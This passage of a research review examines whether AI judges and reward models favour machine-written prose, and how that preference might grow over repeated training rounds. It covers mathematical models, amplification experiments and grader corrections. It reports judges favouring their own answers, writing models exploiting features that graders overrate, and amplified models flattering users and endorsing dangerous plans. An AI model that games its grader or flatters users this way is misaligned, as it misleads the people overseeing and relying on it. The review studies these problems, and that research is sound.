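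These panels mostly judged logic, safety or chatbot answers, so their shared errors aren't direct evidence of a shared taste in prose. The effective number of judges can also fail to reflect such a taste, because the correlation behind it measures whether judges err on the same items and leaves out any bias that affects all items equally. Suppose five judges each choose the machine text 89% of the time, as the selectors of Laurito and colleagues did on average for GPT-4's product descriptions, and that their exceptions occur independently of one another. Their errors would be uncorrelated, so the effective number of judges would be five. Yet a majority vote would amplify their shared preference, choosing the machine text 99% of the time, whereas averaging their choices would leave the rate at 89%.

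Choosing judges for their differences can improve a panel. Li, Yu and Li replaced up to two strong but redundant judges with weaker ones, which raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. But a new judge that makes different mistakes about logic won't counter a shared preference for machine style unless it lacks that preference. Schaffelder and Gatt's retraining didn't produce a suitable judge. After training on human answers, the 8B judge could barely compare summaries, and the 70B judge still gave human summaries an average score of only 0.10.

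## Repeated rounds of training: predictions and an experiment

Schaffelder and Gatt retrained their judges only once, so their results can't show whether a preference would grow over repeated rounds of training. Several mathematical models predict when it would, and Roe and colleagues have followed seven traits through repeated rounds.

### A simple model of the loop

Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's texts is in machine style. A developer draws texts in random pairs, and a grader keeps one text from each pair. If both are in machine style, the kept text is too. If only one is, the grader keeps that one 60% of the time. The share of machine style among the kept texts is then

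$$p' = p^2 + 0.6 \times 2p(1-p) = 1.2p - 0.2p^2$$

The next model trains on the kept texts and reproduces their share of machine-style text exactly. Starting from 0.50, the share rises to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 in the first three rounds, reaches 0.89 after ten, and approaches 1. The grader's preference stays the same, so at this stage the calculation explains only how machine style spreads in writing.

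Adding fresh text limits the spread of machine style. If half of each round's training text is fresh and has a machine-style share of 0.50, the loop settles at a share of about 0.55. The fresh text then affects the result much more than the grader does. If the fresh text's machine-style share were 0.24, roughly the share of web pages that Visokay and colleagues estimated contain AI text, the loop would settle at 0.28.

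If the fresh text were entirely human, machine style could even die out. While machine style is rare, the grader multiplies its share by about 1.2 each round. Replacing a sixth of the training text with human text multiplies the share by 5/6, which cancels that growth, and replacing more drives the share towards zero. More human text is needed if the grader's preference is stronger. Laurito and colleagues' selectors chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time. With a grader like that, human text would have to make up more than 44% of the mix for machine style to die out.

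Entrenchment also requires the grader to change. Suppose the developer retrains it each round on the current texts, and it then picks machine style from mixed pairs at a rate of $0.5 + 0.2p$. This rate still starts at 0.6, but it now rises as machine style spreads.

| Fresh text in each round | Final machine-style share, fixed grader | Final machine-style share, changing grader | Changing grader's final rate |
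|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Retraining the grader makes little difference when half the text is fresh, because machine style never becomes common enough to change the grader much. With 10% fresh text, the two effects noticeably reinforce each other.

The outcome also depends on how the grader responds to its training. Xion and Nejdl's retrievers tended to favour the kind of text they had trained on. If a grader favoured whichever style was more common, and no fresh text was added, the style that started with more than half of the text would grow towards a share of 1.

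Among other simplifications, the model treats style as all or nothing, so once every text is in machine style, the grader can no longer select by style. In practice, a grader could still favour the more machine-like of two machine texts.

### Selection with a fixed grader

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a general version of this loop. A user or reward model chooses one of $K$ outputs, each with probability proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is the output's reward. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and a 60% preference for one output corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.41.

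They proved that if each model trains only on the chosen outputs of the last one, the average of $e^r$ rises every round until it reaches its maximum. The rise in each round is at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the first model can produce. Growth is therefore fastest while outputs still differ in reward, and it stops once they all score the same. Applied to the worked model, the formula guarantees that the share rises from 0.50 to at least 0.54 in the first round, and the actual figure is 0.55.

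If the first model has some chance of producing a top-scoring output, the loop ends with only top-scoring outputs, in the same relative proportions as at the start. A grader that scored outputs only on whether they were in machine style would therefore preserve the variety within machine-style writing, while one with narrower criteria would remove more of it.

As the number of candidates grows, the effect of each round of selection approaches multiplying an output's probability by $e^r$, apart from rescaling. After $t$ rounds the factor is $e^{tr}$, which matches the ideal end point of reinforcement learning with a penalty strength $\beta$ of $1/t$. Ten rounds of training on selected text would therefore have the same effect as one complete reinforcement learning run with $\beta$ at 0.1. Choosing from pairs has a smaller effect. In the worked model, it moves the share from 0.50 to 0.55 in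 the first round, while choosing from a very large number of candidates would move it to 0.60.

Ferbach and colleagues also analysed loops that mix in text or images from a fixed reference source, such as real data. The average of $e^r$ still ends up above its starting level, but the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference. They prove this limit only when the selected outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, which is half for pairs and a quarter for choices among four. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the worked model with exactly half fresh text falls just outside it and still settles.

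These results assume that the reward never changes, that it has an upper limit, and that each new model learns its training distribution perfectly. The experiments used simple artificial data and small images. In one, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its own label. This didn't directly favour any type of image, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the proportions of aeroplanes, cats and other classes became increasingly uneven. When the team mixed in real images, the proportions stayed roughly equal.

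Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that preference training on language models can amplify a trait that merely accompanies better answers. A grader could amplify machine style in the same way, by rewarding another quality that happens to accompany it.

### Model collapse

Repeated training can also degrade models without any grader. In model collapse, models trained on their predecessors' outputs gradually lose quality and variety, partly because each finite sample misses some rarer possibilities. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this, and both Roe and colleagues and Ferbach and colleagues cite their work.

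The main reply is that developers don't have to discard their real data. Roe and colleagues cite Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that keeping real data alongside synthetic data can prevent collapse. This is reassuring about quality but doesn't rule out a lasting shift in style. In the worked model, fresh text stops the share of machine style from reaching 1, but the share stays higher than in the fresh text itself. "Real data" in these studies also means data from outside the loop, a description that no longer fits new web pages well.

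### Drift towards what a model already favours

With a neutral grader, the share in the worked model would stay at 0.50 indefinitely, because each new model copies the proportions in its training text. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) predict a change even without a grader, because their learners don't copy proportions.

Ren and colleagues use a theory called iterated learning, which cognitive scientists developed to explain how languages change as people pass them on. Each learner starts with a prior, meaning its beliefs before it sees any examples. It updates the prior on examples from the previous learner, picks the most probable hypothesis, such as a rule or a way of writing, and uses it to produce examples for the next learner. They proved that if all learners share the same prior, the chain converges on a hypothesis that the prior favours,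 at least over similar ones. If a filter rules out some hypotheses in each round, the chain converges on a favoured one among those that remain.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that learners pick only the most probable hypothesis, because this turns a slight preference into a definite choice. The assumption only approximates how language models behave. Still, the result suggests that repeated training favours whatever the starting model already leans towards, and may not preserve a habit foreign to that model.

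In one experiment, language models invented acronyms, guided by examples from earlier rounds. Acronyms that were also common words became more frequent, as expected if models lean towards common words. In one set of runs, common words made up half the examples at the start. Their share rose to 96% when the models imitated the previous round without a filter, but ended at 50% when a filter passed on only examples with uncommon acronyms. The models learned from examples in their prompts, so their parameters didn't change.

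Another experiment did change the parameters and is closer to AI feedback. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters wrote several answers to each prompt, and another language model ranked them for helpfulness. The researchers then used DPO to train the first model on the best and worst answers. Over many repetitions, the answers kept getting longer and ended up much longer than those from ordinary RLHF. When the researchers told the ranking model to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and helpfulness remained high. When they demanded brevity very strongly, the answers became less helpful.

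Length is a feature that reward models tend to overvalue, so this is direct evidence that repeated AI feedback can increase a stylistic trait. The effect of the instruction suggests that the grader's preference contributed to the growth, in addition to any tendency the model already had. However, the ranking model's instructions stayed the same within each run, and the researchers didn't test whether the trained model favored long answers more than before when used as a judge.

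*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the same theory to repeated fine-tuning, in which each generation of a model is trained on 50,000 passages from the previous one. It argues that passing on this much text slows the amplification of the model's biases but doesn't eliminate it.

### When the grader changes too

The simplest grader that changes between rounds is the writing model itself. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model gives it. This reward favours predictable text by definition, and its scores change whenever the model does. Under the formula for the ideal end point of reinforcement learning, with $\beta$ at 1, each round squares every answer's probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% would become 69% and 31%, then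 84% and 16%, then 96% and 4%.

This mechanism is enough to entrench a preference for machine style, but only if graders judge mainly by predictability. The evidence that they do is mixed, even for search models.

Human preferences might change as well. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, modelled users who choose among a model's outputs and gradually come to prefer whatever it usually produces. They proved two main results:

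- If the model trains only on the outputs users choose, there are many possible end states, each with a single output that the model always produces and users prefer. An output with a large enough head start takes over, which the team calls "winner lock-in".
- If enough of the training data comes from a fixed reference source, there is only one end state, and the loop reaches it from any starting point.

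Both results require much stricter conditions than this summary suggests. The proof of lock-in covers only outputs that already make up more than three-quarters of what the model produces and that users already strongly prefer. When preferences are strong, the guarantee of a single end state holds only if there is very little synthetic data. At the preference strength the team used in its main experiments, the formula would allow less than about one part in ten billion. These are worst-case limits, and the experimental results were much better.

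In those experiments, about 10% of an image model's output was aeroplanes at first, and simulated users preferred aeroplanes. After 20 rounds of training only on images those users chose, aeroplanes made up more than 95% of its output. When users preferred cats, the output shifted towards cats. When 90% of the training images were real, every class stayed near 10% of the output, whatever users preferred at the start.

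This illustrates the power of selection more than the effect of changing preferences. The simulated users adapted by only 1% per round, so at least 82% of their original preference remained after 20 rounds. Users with a fixed taste for aeroplanes would probably have produced much the same result.

If exposure does make people like machine style more, comparing models with people would become less informative, because a model's preference for that style could grow while exceeding the human preference by less. A developer who returned to human raters would also recover less of the original human taste.

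*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) studies users who disagree with one another. According to Wei and colleagues' summary, mixing in reference data also makes the loop converge in this case, even when the users' choices are noisy.

In practice, several companies' models also learn from one another's text. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, proved that two models exchanging data will settle into a stable state if both use enough real data. The proof assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped training loss, which large language models don't have. They also found that increasing the share of human-selected text in one model's training can make that model fit its users' preferences worse. The selected text changes the other model, whose output then returns as training data and can counteract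 the improvement. A company that corrected its own grader could similarly undo some of the benefit by continuing to train on a competitor's text.

Developers often retrain reward models on answers from the language model they are training, so that the scores remain accurate as its writing changes. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that this can reinforce the reward model's errors, because the language model finds answers that the reward model overrates and those answers fill the next set of training data. In a simulation where the true quality of every output was known, the language model first approached the best output and then drifted away from it. This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. By analogy, a small reward model that can't recognise good writing might rely on style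 instead, though the simulation had nothing resembling style.

Gauthier and colleagues' correction lowers an answer's score if the reward model appears to be overrating it. They tested it on Llama 3.2 1B, with another model of the same size supplying the preference labels. Excluding ties, the corrected version beat ordinary training in 63.2% of comparisons when the correction could use those labels, and in 54.6% when it had to estimate the error from recent changes in the reward model's scores. In the second test, 374 of the 817 comparisons were ties. The labelling model never changed, so the loop always had a fixed outside standard. It would not have one if each generation labelled data for the next. The mathematical argument also assumes that the reward model has a single best solution, which they accept isn't generally true of large neural networks.

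### Seven traits over repeated rounds

Theory can show that growth is possible, but its assumptions are too strong for it to predict how often growth happens in real language models. Roe and colleagues tested this with seven traits: a mystical, effusive manner they call "bliss", superstitious optimism ("lucky"), flattery of the user, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, harmful advice, and pessimism about NVIDIA's stock.

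They first trained an initial model on a small set of machine-written examples of one trait. This "seed model" then wrote new texts, usually answers to open-ended questions about work, health or personal dilemmas. The next model trained on those texts, wrote its own, and so on. They used three training methods:

1. In SFT, each new model learned to imitate the previous model's answers.
2. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it learned from free-form documents that the previous model had written from a neutral opening phrase.
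3. In DPO, the preferred answer in each pair came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model.

In most runs of the first two methods, every round restarted from the initial model, so the trait could pass from one round to the next only through the text. For DPO, the team compared restarting from the initial model with continuing from the previous round's parameters.

GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait for trait strength and coherence, both from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the trait score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's. This threshold is reasonable for excluding small fluctuations, but a run whose seed model scored above 85 could not qualify.

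| Method | Each round started from | What happened to the traits |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | initial model | mostly persisted or decayed |
| Documents | initial model | amplified in 12 of 270 runs |
| Documents | previous model | no significant amplification |
| DPO | initial model | mostly no amplification |
| DPO | previous model | grew reliably for "lucky" and "bliss", less for others |

Of the 12 amplified document runs, five were for bliss, five for NVIDIA and two for harmful advice. Growth was sensitive to the amount of data. In the SFT experiments, the lucky trait grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Larger samples made the results steadier but did not make the traits grow. With 250 or 1,000 examples per round, bliss stayed at about the same level, and in some runs it lasted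 at least 20 rounds.

One plausible explanation is that growth in the small runs was partly luck. A sample of thirty texts can easily show a trait unusually strongly, and the next model learns it, whereas a sample of a thousand will usually be closer to the average. If so, this kind of amplification should be rare in commercial training, which uses far more text.

The replications also suggest that amplification depended partly on chance. The team repeated settings that had produced amplification under SFT, keeping the same seed model but changing the random numbers used in later rounds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts (25.3%). When they also retrained the seed model, the trait grew in only one of 170.

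That second figure probably exaggerates how fragile amplification is. For some traits, adding or removing two seed examples made the difference between a weak trait and a strong one, so a retrained seed model often failed to acquire the trait, leaving little for later rounds to amplify. Results also varied between traits. Hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 attempts with the original seed model, while the "lucky" trait grew again in none of 20.

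### Why carrying over the parameters matters

The DPO results follow naturally from the penalty for drifting. In these experiments, the penalty in each round applied to changes from whichever model that round started with. If a trait earned a fixed reward $r$, the ideal end points after $t$ rounds would be

$$\pi_{\text{restarted}} \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_{\text{carried over}} \propto \pi_0\, e^{tr/\beta}$$

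where $\pi_0$ is the initial model. A restart puts the same limit on the trait every time. When the parameters carry over, each round adds another push and the penalty no longer protects the original behaviour.

Even with restarts, the lucky trait grew in one configuration, which combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, but it stopped increasing after the second round. With the parameters carried over, it could keep increasing until it was extreme. The trait also grew when the team took the rejected answers from the model two rounds back instead of from the initial model.

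Carrying over the parameters wasn't enough by itself, since it produced no significant growth in the document experiments. In repeated SFT runs with the original seed model, hopelessness grew about as often with restarts (20 of 30) as without them (16 of 30). DPO differs because it pushes the model away from rejected answers as well as towards preferred ones, so successive rounds all push in the same direction.

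The experiment's design set that direction, because the newer model's answer always counted as better and no grader compared the answers. Roe and colleagues meant this to represent users who consistently prefer the latest model, which is an extreme assumption. The result shows what such a preference would do over several rounds, but it gives no evidence that real graders have it.

### Coherence as a brake

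Traits that grew stronger often damaged the writing. Under SFT, the lucky model reached almost the maximum trait score with answers that were mostly emojis, and hopeless models got stuck repeating apologies. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural protection, because developers are unlikely to release a model that writes like this or to reuse its text.

The protection was weaker under DPO. Coherence scores mostly stayed high as the trait grew, although sentences became much shorter. In successful runs, the range of plausible next words widened at first, so the models weren't repeating one answer. Flattery was an exception among the SFT traits because the amplified models still wrote fluently while endorsing dangerous plans.

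The coherence check might not limit machine style at all. A language model that scores coherence is unlikely to mark down polished, regular prose, because coherent answers from language models usually look like that. The flattering models settled into a familiar formula, "You're not just X, you're Y". Roe and colleagues quote it as a sign of repetition but didn't count how often it appeared, so it's unclear whether it became more common from round to round.

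### What the experiment leaves out

The traits were personas and beliefs, and machine style might behave differently. According to iterated learning, a chain of models should drift towards what the initial model already favours. An ordinary chat model doesn't favour mystical bliss or superstition, so each restart would tend to weaken them. But the released chat models used in the SFT and DPO experiments write in machine style by default, so restarting from one of them would restore it. Juzek and Ward's word counts suggest that a model that has only been pretrained is less likely to have this default.

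Roe and colleagues also never trained a grader from one round to the next or asked their models to judge other texts. They tested whether a trait in writing is passed on, so whether a preference for it would grow remains open. They found that traits tend to persist without growing, which agrees with two other results. Preference leakage survived training through an intermediate model, and DeepSeek-R1's signature persisted in later models without growing steadily.

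The experiments were also small, with a few dozen to about a thousand examples per round, short conversations, and models from only two families. No round mixed in human text, though doing so would probably have weakened the traits further.

### Which version resembles commercial training

Commercial training has elements of both versions. Within a generation, developers carry parameters from one stage to the next, as NVIDIA did during several rounds of reinforcement learning against its chat grader. This resembles the DPO runs in which traits grew, except that a real grader compares answers on many qualities and won't always favour the newest style. The danger is greatest if each round measures drift from the previous round's model instead of from a fixed earlier model. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of successive DPO rounds for this reason.

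A newly pretrained model is closer to a restart. But their restarts returned to the same initial model, whereas a company's next model usually trains on more recent web text, which contains more machine writing. The starting point can therefore move towards machine style, so restarting would remove less of it. Companies rarely disclose whether a minor update is newly pretrained or continues from the previous version.

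Another difference is that the SFT experiments tested imitation without a grader choosing the best answers, whereas NVIDIA used a reward model to select its chat examples. Ferbach and colleagues analysed this kind of selection, which can strengthen a style even when every new model starts afresh. A reward signal had also scored OpenAI's goblin metaphors before they reached later training data. The low rate of amplification under plain imitation may therefore underestimate the rate in commercial SFT.

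Restarting the writing model also does not reset the grader. A developer may use last year's model, or a reward model trained on its verdicts, to grade a newly pretrained model. Like the small judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts, a new grader could inherit its predecessor's preference.

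## Attempts to remove the preference from graders

If a new grader can inherit its predecessor's preference, developers have to correct the grader as well as the writing model. They can disguise the text the grader reads, change how it grades, or train it on better judgments. Most of these experiments target self-preference or a single feature such as length, so they provide less evidence about removing the preference for machine text over human text.

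### Disguising the author

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to stop judges from recognising their own answers. Five open models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. They then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. When the judge's own answer was the wrong one, recognising it as its own had a correlation of 0.63 with choosing it.

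The disguise was very light. Another model replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms, and the judges then chose their own wrong answers less often. Mahbub and Feng give exact figures for four additional judges:

| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong: before | After | Own answers recognised, all cases: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
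| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Across all pairs with one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three, by at most 2.8 points (DeepSeek-V3). Human raters found no difference in quality across 500 examples, so the swaps don't seem to have worked by making the answers worse. It is less clear that they worked by preventing recognition, because Mistral Small improved the most even though it had rarely recognised its own answers before the swaps.

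Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the competing answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style, but the judges recognised and chose their own wrong answers more often than before. This is probably because, once the styles match, a judge picks the answer it agrees with, which tends to be the one it gave earlier. Style still had some effect of its own. When the researchers swapped the explanations, the three larger judges were more likely to choose the correct option if it came with their own explanation.

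Agreement about facts should matter less for a story or a product description, so disguising an answer might work better there. But changing two words leaves nearly all of the machine style in place, and every answer in this experiment was machine-written. A developer could have a fixed model restyle every candidate answer before the grader reads it. That would stop the grader from rewarding the original style, but also from rewarding good prose.

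### Splitting the verdict into parts

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the 20 models' answers to 100 everyday requests, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The measure of self-preference was

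$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{others}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{own}}$ is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer in both orders. For pairs of other models' answers, the team designated one answer as the target, and $\rho_{\text{others}}$ is the share in which the judge chose the target in both orders. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Scores ranged from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

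These scores may not measure self-preference. Each pair of other models' answers counts twice, once with each answer as the target, so $\rho_{\text{others}}$ is half the share of pairs on which the judge gave a consistent verdict. Subtracting it corrects for indecisive judges but not for style. If LongCat writes in a way that most judges like, it will often choose its own answers for the same reason other judges do. Checking how other judges rated the same answers, as Malik and colleagues did with reward models, would separate self-preference from a shared taste for LongCat's style. Some figures are also hard to reconcile. One Qwen model scores 0.124 overall but at least 0.336 on each of the three task types that make up 86% of the requests.

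The correction changes only the prompt. The judge picks the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins on most of these is chosen. In four judges that had strongly favoured their own answers, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The bias of the other three must have fallen by only 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the team calculated the 31.5%. Yang and colleagues say the judges' accuracy remained comparable on pairs where one answer was clearly better.

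This method probably wouldn't do much to reduce the preference for machine style if the style leads judges to rate every quality higher, as it may have done in the story ratings by Tutone and colleagues.

### Editing the reward model

A reward model's last step is usually a weighted sum. The network turns an answer into a vector $h$, and the score is $w \cdot h$ plus a constant. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, correct the weights $w$ and leave the rest of the network alone. They first learn which patterns in $h$ correspond to seven named features: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, flattery and emoji. For each feature they estimate a direction $C$ in which $h$ tends to move as the feature becomes stronger, then reduce the weights along it:

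$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, movement along $C$ no longer affects the score. The team picks the $\lambda$ that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a set amount. For each new set of answers, the method applies the edits for the features that seem to influence the scores most, without using labels for which answers people preferred.

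Editing five reward models raised their average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on one test of resistance to bias and from 67.0% to 73.9% on another. On a third test, built from human votes so that style conflicts with quality, it rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, while two methods that retrain the reward model reached only 37% to 38%. Since 50.8% is still about chance, the edited models had mostly stopped being misled by style but had not become good at finding the better answer.

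Liu and colleagues also used one of the edited reward models for reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the results from 1 to 10.

| Writing model | Reward used in training | Average words | Unnecessary verbosity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none (before training) | 274 | 0.53 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | original | 331 | 0.74 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | edited | 285 | 0.58 | 4.53 |
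| Llama 3.2 3B | none (before training) | 301 | 0.66 | 3.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | original | 318 | 0.70 | 4.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | edited | 291 | 0.55 | 4.01 |

This evidence is useful because it shows how the correction affects the writing itself. The original reward made Qwen's answers 57 words longer, while the edited reward added only 11, with no loss of judged quality. However, the quality ratings come from another language model, which may itself favor machine style.

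Fein and colleagues use a similar method, which removes a direction from $h$ itself. Correcting for length lowered average accuracy on a general test of reward models from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to maths problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. But they class reward models' sensitivity to the styles of particular models as resistant to this kind of correction, because it is hard to separate from the content of the answers. That is discouraging, because this sensitivity is much closer to a preference for machine style than a preference for length is.

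Search models seem easier to correct, whether by removing one direction or by balancing their training data. But the machine rewrites in those tests kept the original content, which makes style easier to isolate.

### Learning from writers' edits

A developer can learn from skilled writers' edits instead of listing bad features. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that students from creative-writing master's programmes had edited, making about eight changes to each. The paragraphs had quality scores from before and after editing. The team trained a small reward model, WQRM, on 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs and tested it on several kinds of comparison. The table shows how often graders chose the text that people had preferred.

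| Grader | Human against machine text | Two human texts | Two machine texts, public votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM | 99.8% | 67.3% | 51.0% |
| Pangram (AI detector) | 100% | 47.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | 90.3% | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 67.7% | 67.5% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 25.8% | 68.7% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 47.7% | 55.4% |

Pangram's perfect score in the first column implies that the preferred text was always the human one, so GPT-4o chose the machine text more than nine times in ten. A grader could therefore score 100% just by detecting machine writing, which makes WQRM's near-perfect result weak evidence that it judges quality well. When humans wrote both texts, WQRM did no better than o1 or o3, and on public votes it was close to chance. Skywork's 90.3% is surprising given its low score on StoryRMB, and suggests that a reward model can favour human prose in one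 set of texts and machine prose in another.

The best evidence for WQRM comes from human readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to edit text by finding and rewriting weak phrases. For each of 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, the matching model produced 20 edited versions, and the team discarded any that WQRM scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random edit and the edit that WQRM scored highest. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. When the writers compared two versions, they preferred the one that WQRM scored higher 66% of the time, or 72.2% when the scores differed by more than a point.

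Choosing among the edits therefore helped much more than training the models to edit, which helped only a little by itself. This held for all three types of writing. But the readers, like the editors, came from creative-writing programmes, so WQRM may have learned that group's taste, and other readers might be less impressed. The team also used WQRM only to choose among finished texts, not as a reward for training a model to write.

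### Whether stronger models correct themselves

OpenAI's o3 chose human text much more often than the earlier GPT-4o did. Reasoning before the verdict can't fully explain the change, because o1 also reasons and chose the human text in only about a quarter of pairs. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, did so in 31.5%. Five examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's rate from 7.5% to 39.5%, so part of the preference is fairly easy to change.

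Self-preference doesn't clearly fall as models improve. Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its preference for them. Mahbub and Feng's larger judges were more accurate overall but also more likely to stick with their own wrong answers.

Two studies of recent models reached different results. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked medical answers, and each placed its own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than predicted by their quality, as estimated from the other judges' rankings. The two GPT judges had the largest bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality. Medical answers may give a judge more opportunity to agree with its own earlier opinion, but the studies differ in too many ways to be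 sure that this explains the different results.

### Recognising machine text

Current models can identify machine writing very reliably. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave models a single text, with no tools or examples, and asked who had written it. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly classified the prose of every fully human text and 96.5% of fully machine-written ones. GPT-6.1 Sol's figures were 99.6% and 98.6%. In a larger set, Gemini 4 Carbon mistook only one of 9,687 human texts for machine writing. Human text that a model had rewritten or polished was harder to identify, and the best models caught about 80% of it.

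This ability is new. GPT-4o's accuracy in the same test was 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The 2023 and 2024 models that so often chose machine-written product descriptions probably couldn't reliably identify them, so the preference doesn't depend on recognition.

*The human-authorship halo* describes an experiment with labels that gives some idea of how recognition might affect graders' choices. In it, 13 models and 556 people compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* with GPT-4's versions and chose which better matched a given style.

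| Labels shown | Models chose the machine text | People chose the machine text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 55% |
| Correct | 30% | 48% |
| Reversed | 64% | 62% |

Both groups favoured any text labelled as human-written, and the models did so much more strongly. The effect persisted when the label credited the machine text to "an award-winning AI". If a judge reacts to recognising machine text as it would to a correct label, recognition could reduce how often it chooses that text by about 20 points.

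But recognition may make no difference. Desai and colleagues asked directly about authorship, whereas a judge asked which text is better may never consider who wrote it. Polished prose could still raise its opinion of the content. Recognition could even strengthen the preference if a judge has learned that answers with those features usually earn high rewards. It could also help a judge favour its own company's models. Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon correctly named the company for about 98% or more of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

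Mahbub and Feng measured recognition and preference in the same judges, but the judges were open models from 2024 and 2025, and none of the answers were written by humans. Desai and colleagues tested current models but didn't ask them which text was better. A direct test would give current judges matched human and machine texts, ask about quality and authorship in separate conversations, and check whether preference changes when recognition fails. Lightly edited texts would be the most useful, because the models recognise almost everything else.

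A judge that marked down all text it recognised as machine-written might still not train models to write in a less machine-like style. A detector is also a poor judge of quality, as Pangram's near-chance results on the other comparisons show.

### When the writer finds other features

The main objection to correcting a grader is that the correction covers only known features, while a writing model can exploit any feature the grader still overrates. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of quality (1), length (1) and an unnoticed mannerism (0.5), which vary independently on bell curves of the same width. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model stays the same, removing length from the reward has no effect on the mannerism. But if the developer trains until the model has drifted a fixed distance, the mannerism grows by about a third more than it would have without the correction. The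 gain in quality is also about a third larger, so the writing can improve overall while the mannerism gets worse.

A correction can also reverse the preference it was meant to remove. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, now penalise length. These models sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

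There is less evidence about new features replacing old ones. GPT-6 Astra almost stopped using em dashes but heavily overused phrases such as "rather than". This fits the objection, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a corrected grader was responsible. StoryReward learned to favour uneven sentence lengths, which a writer could exploit. Answers in Liu and colleagues' training runs didn't lose quality, but the team checked only for verbosity and flattery, both on its list.

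In the same work, choosing edits separately for each dataset raised accuracy on the style-conflict test by 18.0 points, compared with 10.1 for the best fixed edit. Using a sample of 200 unlabelled answers led to the same choice as using the full set 97% of the time. A developer could therefore repeat the selection during training as the writing changed, using only a small unlabelled sample, but would still be choosing from the same seven features. The extra training pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues also depend on a list of features, and contextual calibration depends on a set of reference comparisons.

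WQRM doesn't need a list, but choosing the best of 20 edits optimizes against a grader far less than hundreds of training steps do. The graders of Raychev and colleagues had also learned from human-written stories, yet one opening line still came to dominate the output. A stronger test of any correction would train a writing model against the corrected grader for hundreds of steps, then compare all its words and sentence patterns with human prose. People would also need to read the stories in batches to notice such repetition.
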